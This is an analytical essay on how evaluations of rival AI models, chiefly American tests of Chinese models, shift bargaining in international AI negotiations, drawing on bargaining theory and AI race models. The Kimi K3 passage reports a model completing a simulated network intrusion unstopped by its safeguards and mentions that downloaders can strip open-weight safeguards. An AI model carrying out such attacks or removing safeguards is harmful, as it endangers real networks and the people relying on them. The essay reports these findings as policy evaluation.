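# How evaluation results about a rival's AI capabilities shift bargaining positions in international negotiations

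## What a capability evaluation is and how it reaches a negotiation

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, record how many it completes, and report a score or a finding. AI companies run these tests to compare products. Governments run them too, sometimes on models from a rival country. An official negotiating over AI issues such as training limits, chip sales or a channel for reporting accidents may now arrive with a score for the other side's best model. Whether that score changes what either side demands, concedes or refuses depends partly on the bargaining and partly on the measurement, since much of the disagreement over who is ahead is about how to measure capability.

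### How a model gets a score

Evaluation tasks range from exam questions to simulated break-ins. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests American and foreign models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. One benchmark consists of 285 hacking puzzles. In another, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train their models on it. For most of the benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks the model solves.

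Other tests come closer to real work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the average number of steps each model completed over ten runs. AISI also compares models' abilities with people's, and these comparisons probably reach ministers more easily. In 2023 models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, and in 2025 they started to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience.

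Scores depend on the testers as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort and tools testers use to get a model's best performance, including how many tokens (fragments of words) they let it read and write. AISI allowed five attempts at each short cyber task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for a run at the company network. The prompt also affects scores. The Chinese developer Z.ai supplies its own prompt for mathematics problems, and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the company's model scored 5–10% lower without it. A success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early. AISI did no special elicitation on the Chinese models in its cyber study and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

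### How scores become months

A negotiator can do little with nine percentages. Newspapers instead report the capability gap, which is how far one country's best model trails another's, usually in months.

CAISI estimates the gap with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals δ, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and then scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where the Chinese model had an even chance, the American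 one should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then plots the scores against release dates to find when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the gap at "about 8 months".

Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, measures the gap between Chinese and American models with its own index and a more mechanical rule. For each day it takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts the time since the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

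The gap between two models can be expressed as a time lag or as a percentage. In mid-December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max stood at 145.3 on Epoch's index, a level that an American model, OpenAI's o3, had passed eight months earlier, in April. The score difference gives a similar lag. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stood at 154.0, or 8.7 points higher, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which puts Qwen3-Max seven and a half months behind. As a percentage, the Chinese model was less than 6% behind, which sounds tiny but doesn't mean much on a scale with an arbitrary zero. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a gap of up to nine months, which need not contradict the 3 percent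 figure.

The gap in months is also imprecise, because capability rises in jumps as models are released, and the trailing Chinese model rarely has an exact American equivalent. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that matching it to the next American model above or below misstates the gap in one direction or the other, and prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' models.

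But the choice of tasks probably matters more than this arithmetic. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but 44% against 78% on PortBench. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from the previous December on CAISI's overall measure and one from February on cyber, so it was six or four months behind, depending on whether a negotiator cares about overall capability or cyber.

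### Who produces the result

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI put it level with models that were eight months old. The gap came largely from benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out, so neither side need have made anything up. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up. A developer knows its model best and can test it first, but it also chooses which results to publish. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any scores, which is a safeguard against the same kind of selection.

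Government testers have their own interests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking firm, shows a fairly steady one. Government results can also fail to reach anyone. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do. During that time, negotiators had only public information to go on.

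Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis have less at stake in the results, but they also disagree with one another, and their rankings soon go out of date. Assessments of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, varied widely by evaluator. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it took first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a public ranking site, within hours of its launch in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month and ninth by mid-September. The British and American government testers, who looked only at its cyber skills, placed it significantly below the newest frontier models.

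All of these sources require access to the model. To assess a secret one, a state relies on intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities as ways to learn how capable a hidden project is. For systems already in use, it suggests watching their economic effects or interacting with them. States can also use intelligence to learn how a rival got its results. On 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Outsiders can seldom check the evidence behind such a statement, though they can rerun a public benchmark.

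### What the two sides bargain over

A state's outside option is what it can expect if talks over AI fail, given its own models, its rival's models and the race between them. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to their outside options. If there are none, negotiating skill cannot produce a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that states on the edge of war nearly always have such a range, because fighting harms both sides. One reason they still fail to agree is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it.

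Testing a rival's model reveals some of the rival's private information, but only about its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that has gained a decisive advantage through AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, and no benchmark measures this intention.

The two sides might agree, for example, to maintain parity, or rough equality of capability. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes two nations, one of which leads in AI. The leader can race ahead or sign an agreement that preserves parity. The other nation is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme before it produces benefits. The trailing nation loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but an attack looks better to it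 if they arrive abruptly.

### Three ways a result could move a negotiator

An evaluation result most obviously affects a negotiation by changing the estimate of who is ahead. A state that learns its lead is larger than it thought has a better outside option and can hold out for more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly assumes that a state's gain from signing may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state, which the paper takes to be about seven months.

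A result can also reveal a danger that both sides share. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both a clear lag and a shared danger. The model reached step 17 of the company-network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never achieved full control of the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. But in one run out of ten, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack by itself, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was a much easier target than a real bank. Still, Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (the trained parameters, with which anyone can run it), and people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and attack targets in any country, including China. News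 of such a danger makes having no agreement worse for both sides, which widens the bargaining range regardless of who is ahead.

How long a lead will last also matters. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders, and found that in cyber this gap had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Time matters to the state that is behind, too. Pruet and colleagues argue that a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's AI.

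These effects can pull in opposite directions, as an invented case shows. Country A leads, and its negotiators have assumed a steady lead of six months over country B. A's institute tests B's newest open-weight model and reports that:

- the model is nine months behind;
- it completed a simulated attack on a water utility in three runs out of ten, and no safeguard stopped it;
- B's engineers trained it with a new method that needs far fewer of the chips A refuses to sell.

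The nine months should make A tougher, because it can now expect to do better without a deal. The water utility should make A more accommodating, because A wants B to keep the next such model off the internet and will have to offer something in return. The training method could have either effect. A's lead is about to shrink, which gives A a reason to trade it while B will still give something for it, but if A distrusts B it may prefer to use the time to pull further ahead. B is weaker today than A had supposed and has good reason to stall until that changes. A prediction that A would be tougher, based only on the headline figure, might well have been wrong.

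### What counts as an effect

"Shifting a bargaining position" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Confidence is what officials privately believe about their own side's strength, and it can stay the same even when evaluation results change. A national security expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said the field has a "visceral belief gap" rather than a shortage of information.

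Public posture is what officials say. NDTV reported that after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. He was using a Chinese model to argue about domestic policy, so his statement does not show what Washington would offer Beijing.

Willingness to talk means whether a government agrees to meet, as Washington and Beijing did over AI in 2026. Governments sometimes agree to meet to look reasonable or to find out what the other side knows.

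Terms conceded are what a state gives up, for example by limiting training, admitting inspectors or changing export rules. They are the hardest to observe and the closest to what people usually mean by bargaining power. A test result could raise a government's confidence, sharpen its speeches and bring it into negotiations without changing the terms it agrees to.

### Why most of the evidence comes from the United States and China

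Few countries make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. According to Epoch AI, every model at the very front since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed closely enough that the size of the gap is debatable.

The two countries also release their models differently. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed and outsiders can use them only through an interface the developer controls. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai for anything. For the American models in the same comparison, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A Chinese institute would have to test the public versions with their safeguards on, if the companies gave it access at all. The US government can therefore test most Chinese models directly, while the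 Chinese government depends much more on what American companies and government testers choose to publish.

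## What bargaining theory predicts when a capability is revealed

According to Fearon, the central puzzle about war is why the two sides don't first find a deal that both prefer to fighting, since one nearly always exists. Each side's expectation of gaining more than it loses isn't enough to explain war, because a peaceful deal could give each the same expected gain without the costs.

One obstacle to a deal is private information about strength. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when both sides agree on who is stronger, but one will later have a reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but thought that states can usually resolve these by adding money or other issues to the deal. A test result for a rival's AI model can reduce the problem of private information, but it can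 also create a new commitment problem.

### Dividing 100

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of what they both want from AI, such as markets, chips and a say over the rules. If they fail to agree, they enter an unrestrained contest, which might be an all-out race with sanctions and sabotage. A wins all 100 units with probability p, and otherwise B wins them. Each side loses 10 units by competing, whoever wins. In Fearon's version, the contest is a war, the prize is $100 and the cost is $20.

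A expects 100p − 10 from the contest and will refuse any smaller share. B expects 100(1 − p) − 10, so it will leave A at most 100p + 10. If p is 0.5, A's share can lie between 40 and 60. This bargaining range is 20 units wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

Now a test shows that A's models are better than anyone thought, and both sides accept that p is 0.7. The range moves to 60–80. A deal is no harder to find, because the range is as wide as before, but A will now accept no less than 60, which was the most it could have hoped for earlier. If the two had already agreed on an even split, A would want to reopen it. A smaller surprise might have changed nothing. At p = 0.6 the range runs from 50 to 70, so A would still just accept an even split. The lower the costs of the contest, the smaller the change in the estimate needed to upset an existing deal.

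The outcome is different if only A believes the result. A now puts p at 0.75, while B thinks A rigged the test and keeps its estimate at 0.5. A needs at least 65 and B offers at most 60, so no deal is possible. If A is right, B would do better to give A 65 and keep 35, because its expected payoff from the contest is only 15. But B refuses because it expects 40 from the contest.

| A's estimate of p | B's estimate of p | Least A accepts | Most B gives | A's share in a deal |
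|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 40–60 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 | 80 | 60–80 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 55–60 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | no deal |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 40 | 85 | 40–85 |

A deal exists as long as A's estimate of p exceeds B's by no more than 0.2, the combined costs as a share of the prize. Within that limit, a higher estimate by A only narrows the range of possible deals. In the table's last row, B's estimate is higher than A's, which makes a deal easier. A result that both sides believe therefore changes the terms, but a result that favors the side that produced it can make a deal impossible if the other side rejects it.

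### Why the two sides cannot just compare notes

If disagreement is so harmful, A and B should share what they know and settle on one estimate. Fearon lists several reasons why they might still differ: leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric, analysts may read the same complicated evidence differently, or one side may have private information. He counts only private information as a fully rational explanation, reasoning that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate.

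Part of the disagreement over Chinese models comes from choices about measurement rather than from secrecy. DeepSeek and CAISI differed over V4 Pro mainly because they counted different benchmarks, and neither could have settled that by disclosing more about the model. Fearon suspected that leaders' limited ability to handle complexity might cause more disagreements about relative power than secrecy does.

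Private information can lead to a contest even when neither side is overconfident. Suppose B makes A a single offer without knowing whether A is strong (p = 0.7) or weak (p = 0.5). A strong A will accept 60 or more, and a weak A will accept 40 or more. If B offers 60, A accepts either way and B keeps 40. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak, but a strong A refuses and B expects only 20 from the resulting contest. The low offer is better for B if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below one half. At a 30% chance, B expects 48 from the low offer and a certain 40 from the high one, so it makes the low offer despite knowing there is a 30% risk of a contest. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this trade-off as typical of models with private information, in which the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

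If A announced that it was strong, B could not rely on the announcement, because a weak A would say the same to raise its share from 40 to 60. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a claim that is as easy to make when false as when true. Fearon proves for a similar model that cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the state making the demand does not choose at random. A has to send a costly signal, an act that a weaker state would find too expensive. Building weapons and mobilising troops can both be costly signals, though mobilising may itself cause the war.

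A difficult test resembles a costly signal because a weak state cannot pass it. It works only if B trusts the tester, and how much B should believe a result it cannot check is a separate problem. Even a trusted test does not benefit every state. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is strong, it offers 60 to be safe, and a weak A gets 20 more than it would if B knew the truth. A government whose models are worse than its rival fears therefore has good reason to keep foreign testers away from them.

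States also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own little-tested army had improved. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, but the tsar's government saw no need to concede anything to a power it considered weaker. Japan could not change Russia's view because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

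The result about cheap talk assumes that states bargain over a single issue. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models states that bargain over two issues at once and finds that cheap talk about resolve can then dramatically change what the other side believes and does. Governments that negotiate over AI are usually also negotiating over tariffs, chips or territory, so their diplomats' statements may influence the other side more than the one-issue model predicts. But Trager's result concerns how much a state cares about an issue, so it gives a rival no more reason to believe an unverified claim that a secret model is very good.

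### When the result is about next year

A test can show how fast A is getting stronger, as well as how strong it is today. Information about how fast A is getting stronger can prevent a deal even if both sides believe it.

In a two-year version of the example, the two sides have 100 to divide each year. A contest this year settles both years and costs each side 10. A's chance of winning is 0.3 today, but tests of its new training method show that it will be 0.9 next year, and neither side disputes this. If B forces a contest now, it expects 70% of 200 minus its cost of 10, or 130. If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year A will leave B only what B could expect from a contest, which is 10% of 100 minus 10, or nothing. Waiting therefore gives B at most 100 in total, so B prefers to force a contest now.

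Both sides would be better off with a deal that gave B all 100 this year and 40 next year. B would have 140 instead of 130, and A would have 60 instead of 50. But next year A could get 80 from a contest, and no court could make it settle for 60, so B doesn't accept A's promise to do so. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.5, B could count on 40 next year without any promise and would do better to wait. In this example, B is equally well off either way if A's chance rises to 0.6.

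In Powell's general form of the argument, if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising side is certain to want to go back on its word, so the side that is temporarily stronger uses its power while it still can. Fearon adds that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Agreement between the two sides about their relative power does not prevent early action, because it is part of what makes acting early rational.

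In AI, early action might mean sabotage, tightening export controls while they are still effective, or refusing a long agreement. A also has little reason to sign a long agreement when the terms it can get are at their worst. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and rates the commitment problem as the larger contributor to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

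The same problem affects deals over anything that makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Selling advanced chips carries a somewhat similar risk, because the seller may face a stronger rival in the next round of talks. A test that shows how much the rival could do with a few more chips makes them harder to trade.

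The rising state can avoid a contest if it can limit its own growth. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory let others make gains too, so they had less reason to attack it. In the example, A could avoid the contest by holding its chance of winning next year to 0.6 or less, provided B could see that it had done so.

Information about a rival's aims can also make agreement less likely. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly how much its rival needs will always concede that much, because conceding leaves it better off than fighting. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims at first and made larger and larger concessions. It went to war after it had become more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Britain had learned about Hitler's ambitions,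 which no test of German weapons would have revealed, so the case is more a warning about information in general than about capability tests.

### Why a strong state may keep quiet

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) shows why a strong state might prefer to look weak, whereas in the simple model it always wants its rival to know it is strong. In Slantchev's model, the rival can prepare for the fight after talks break down, and it will prepare harder if it knows its opponent is strong.

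Suppose, for example, that A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100. If they fight, a strong A wins with probability 0.7 if B is unprepared and 0.5 if B has prepared, while a weak A wins with probability 0.5 or 0.45. Preparing takes 10 from B's payoff, but the better odds add 20 against a strong A and 5 against a weak one, so B will prepare if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above one third. A strong A therefore wants B to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they fight. Slantchev finds that a strong state will sometimes deal with this by making the same modest demand as a weak state. It gets less if the rival accepts, but keeps the advantage of surprise if the rival refuses.

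His example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American leaders deciding whether to push on into North Korea looked for signs that China would fight. They saw few troop movements and no air-raid precautions in Beijing, and concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea along mountain roads. The men had to freeze if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. A visible deployment might have deterred the Americans, but it would also have exposed the army to American bombers.

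Slantchev concludes that the absence of a costly signal does not prove weakness. Similarly, a low score for a rival's published models does not prove that the rival lacks a better one, since a developer could keep it to itself. How likely this is depends partly on who is hiding the capability. An AI company that conceals its best model may lose sales and investment, which was not a concern for the Chinese army when it hid its strength. A government might accept that loss for a model with military uses, but a company would probably have less reason to accept it for a coding assistant.

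### When states choose to reveal

Slantchev's model covers a crisis that may end in war within weeks. In a rivalry that lasts decades, a state may never use a hidden capability, and gains nothing from it in negotiations. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in this position reveal secret capabilities more often than earlier scholars assumed. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it by other means, since losing it would then matter less, or if it doubts that the rival can develop a countermeasure.

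Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give an example of each extreme, one capability that the United States kept secret and one that it revealed. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed CANOPY WING, a programme to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States had no substitute for it, and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The release revealed that the United States could listen in, but it had other ways to do so, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

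Green and Long's main evidence comes from the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by building quieter boats. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and Green and Long report that the United States took years to recover even some of what it lost. Later, American officials became more open. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) found that official statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that the submarines were targets.

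*Conceal or Reveal?* treats this history as confirming its predictions. The history does fit them, but it is weaker evidence that the United States gained anything by revealing the capability. The Center for Naval Analyses thought the Soviets would have expected the hunt anyway, since they would have done the same with the same means. Soviet submarines did retreat to protected waters near home, but Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, mentions other reasons for the retreat besides better American tracking, including longer-range missiles and an old Soviet preference for defence. Green and Long's theory covers when the owner of a secret discloses it, but not what the rival then concedes.

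Holmes also objects that a state can reveal a capability while concealing how it works. A navy can show that it can sink ships at a given distance and keep the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long allow for something similar with stealth aircraft. The United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false information about how it worked, and by 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet system to counter it.

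David Allison and Stephen Herzog replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), where they discussed the risk that technology spreads. Green and Long's conditions are about whether a rival can counter a capability, but a rival that cannot counter it may still copy it, and so may countries that were never the intended audience. This matters a good deal for AI, because news that a method works saves others the work of finding out, even if its owner publishes only the score.

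Some disclosures are meant to provoke the rival rather than inform it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a monograph from a Washington defence think tank, recommends revealing capabilities to prompt a useful reaction, such as wasteful spending on defences. It advises officials to ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost it could counter the capability, and how soon their own side could take the next step. Some of its suggestions are to show off technological dead ends or hint at capabilities that may not exist. Chinese and Russian analysts can read the monograph too, which gives them another reason to doubt American announcements.

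Weak states have their own reasons to disclose capabilities. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu) identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. If the last is common, a dramatic disclosure may come from a state that is losing, so a negotiator who sees one should ask whether the rival has any other undisclosed capabilities.

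### Cyber capabilities and the patch

Green and Long's conditions matter most for cyber capabilities, because a cyber attack often depends on a flaw that the target can repair, whereas a tank still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long mention the methods that the United States allegedly had for disabling North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses those methods exploited, it could fix them, and the United States would lose most or all of the capability.

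How much a state loses by revealing a capability depends on how quickly its rival can counter it. Soviet engineers took about two decades to counter the American submarine tracking that Green and Long describe. The foreword to Cote's study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare dates truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. A software company, however, can sometimes patch a flaw within days. A state that knows of one valuable software flaw therefore has strong reason to hide it, and cannot easily use it in negotiations. The rival may not believe a bare claim that the state can break into its power grid, but if the state shows how, the rival will fix the flaw.

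AI changes this because a model that finds flaws is worth more than any single flaw it finds. Suppose a state's model has found 200 flaws in software its rival uses. The state can demonstrate one, let the rival patch it and keep the other 199, and the model can look for more. Under Green and Long's conditions, this capability is worth revealing because the state can replace the flaw it loses and the rival cannot fix everything at once. A benchmark score on simulated company networks gives away even less, since it shows roughly what a model can do without revealing any weakness in a real network. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure.

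The advantage may not last, however. A rival that takes the score seriously can search its software for flaws, perhaps with its own models, and replace its oldest systems. The score doesn't show which flaws to patch, but the rival can still spend more on defence in general. So the AI's owner has to weigh better terms now against a harder target later, as in Slantchev's model, and it will reveal the capability more readily if it thinks the rival will be slow to respond. A threat against old industrial equipment that is hard to update lasts longer than one against web browsers that update automatically.

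Secrecy also causes problems at home. Green and Long describe American war games in which players without clearance had to trust that secret capabilities existed and worked. One organiser called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Diplomats may be in the same position, since they cannot bargain harder because of a powerful model if they don't know their intelligence agency has it.

### What models of this kind can and cannot show

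Bargaining models are useful mainly for identifying facts that matter more than the size of a test score and that an observer might otherwise fail to record. These facts are whether both sides accepted the result, whether it concerned present strength or future growth, and whether the rival could do anything about it.

Bargaining models don't provide a way to estimate p, the probability of winning, and the example assumed it was 0.7. CAISI can estimate an AI model's chance of completing a task, but nobody knows how to turn that into a probability of winning a contest between the United States and China. It isn't clear what winning would mean. In Fearon's model a war ends and the winner takes the prize, whereas an AI race might go on indefinitely, with both countries gaining from it. Bargaining models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, which poorly describes a government whose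 departments disagree about whether to publish a test result.

Even with good numbers, single cases would remain hard to predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The models also sometimes predict the wrong direction. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Fearon and Powell both predict that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War.

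Greater strength may not bring better terms either. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that a threatened state worries about getting a reputation for giving in, and that powerful challengers tend to underestimate this worry and offer too little to offset it. Its example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland, which Fearon explains by Stalin's inability to make a binding commitment. Finland's refusal fits both explanations, so it cannot show on its own which one is right.

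The models also assume that leaders revise their view of a rival's strength when they get new information. Fearon looked for cases in which a rival's refusal to back down had persuaded leaders that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear one, although leaders very often changed their minds about a rival's willingness to fight. A test result is more direct evidence of strength than a refusal to back down, and Japan's leaders in 1904 did rely on direct intelligence about Russian forces. But they used it to plan an attack, after months of unsuccessful offers.

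## Whether knowing a rival's progress speeds a race

In the bargaining models, a test result changes how two sides divide something. A result can also change how they develop the technology, for example by leading one of them to skip safety work. Researchers have modelled races to develop AI since at least 2013, and they disagree about whether it helps when rivals know more about each other.

### When ignorance is safer

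*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

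The number µ sets how much capability matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 2, a very capable team can beat a weak one that takes no precautions. If µ is close to 0, the outcome depends mainly on which team takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues compare cases in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. In the last case, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no incentive to undercut the leader as long as s is at most Δ/e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.3 without being undercut,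 which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the chance can fall to 10%.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

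Complete ignorance is always the safest case, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues sum up their result as more knowledge bringing more danger, but the last two columns show a more mixed picture. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble, and a gambler usually wins only if every team is weak. If teams also know their rivals' capability, two strong teams will gamble too when they are close in capability. Learning about the rival makes the race more dangerous in two rows of the table, safer in one, and no different in the other.

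Governments that test their own country's models already know something, so the last two columns matter most to them. A result for a rival's model moves them from one to the other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, and to keep it secret otherwise, though they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

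Luck plays no part in their model, because the higher score wins however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that face a similar trade-off between safety and performance as they deploy a dangerous military technology. It also compares unknown, private and public information, but varies how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and such races are usually more dangerous.

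In both papers, a disclosure can lower the risk by showing rivals that they are far apart, which gives them less reason to compete. Both also describe an opposing effect, which in the 2013 model comes from rivals who learn that they are close and cut their precautions. The main difference is that Armstrong and colleagues fix decisiveness at its maximum, so their percentages may overstate the risk in a race where a lead of a few weeks matters little.

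### Whether the rival is racing at all

A government may care less about how fast its rival is moving than about whether the rival would stop if the government did. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They grant the assumptions used to justify such a race, namely that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing risks war with the other side, loss of control over the AI, and the collapse of democracy at home, so both states would rather hold back together.

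In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching its rival's choice. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above 1/9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

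That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, a state would need q to be above one half. If it were worth less than the 2 that a lone racer gets, the game would be a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Nobody has built superintelligence, so states can only guess how much they would gain from being the only one to have it, and the two sides may guess differently.

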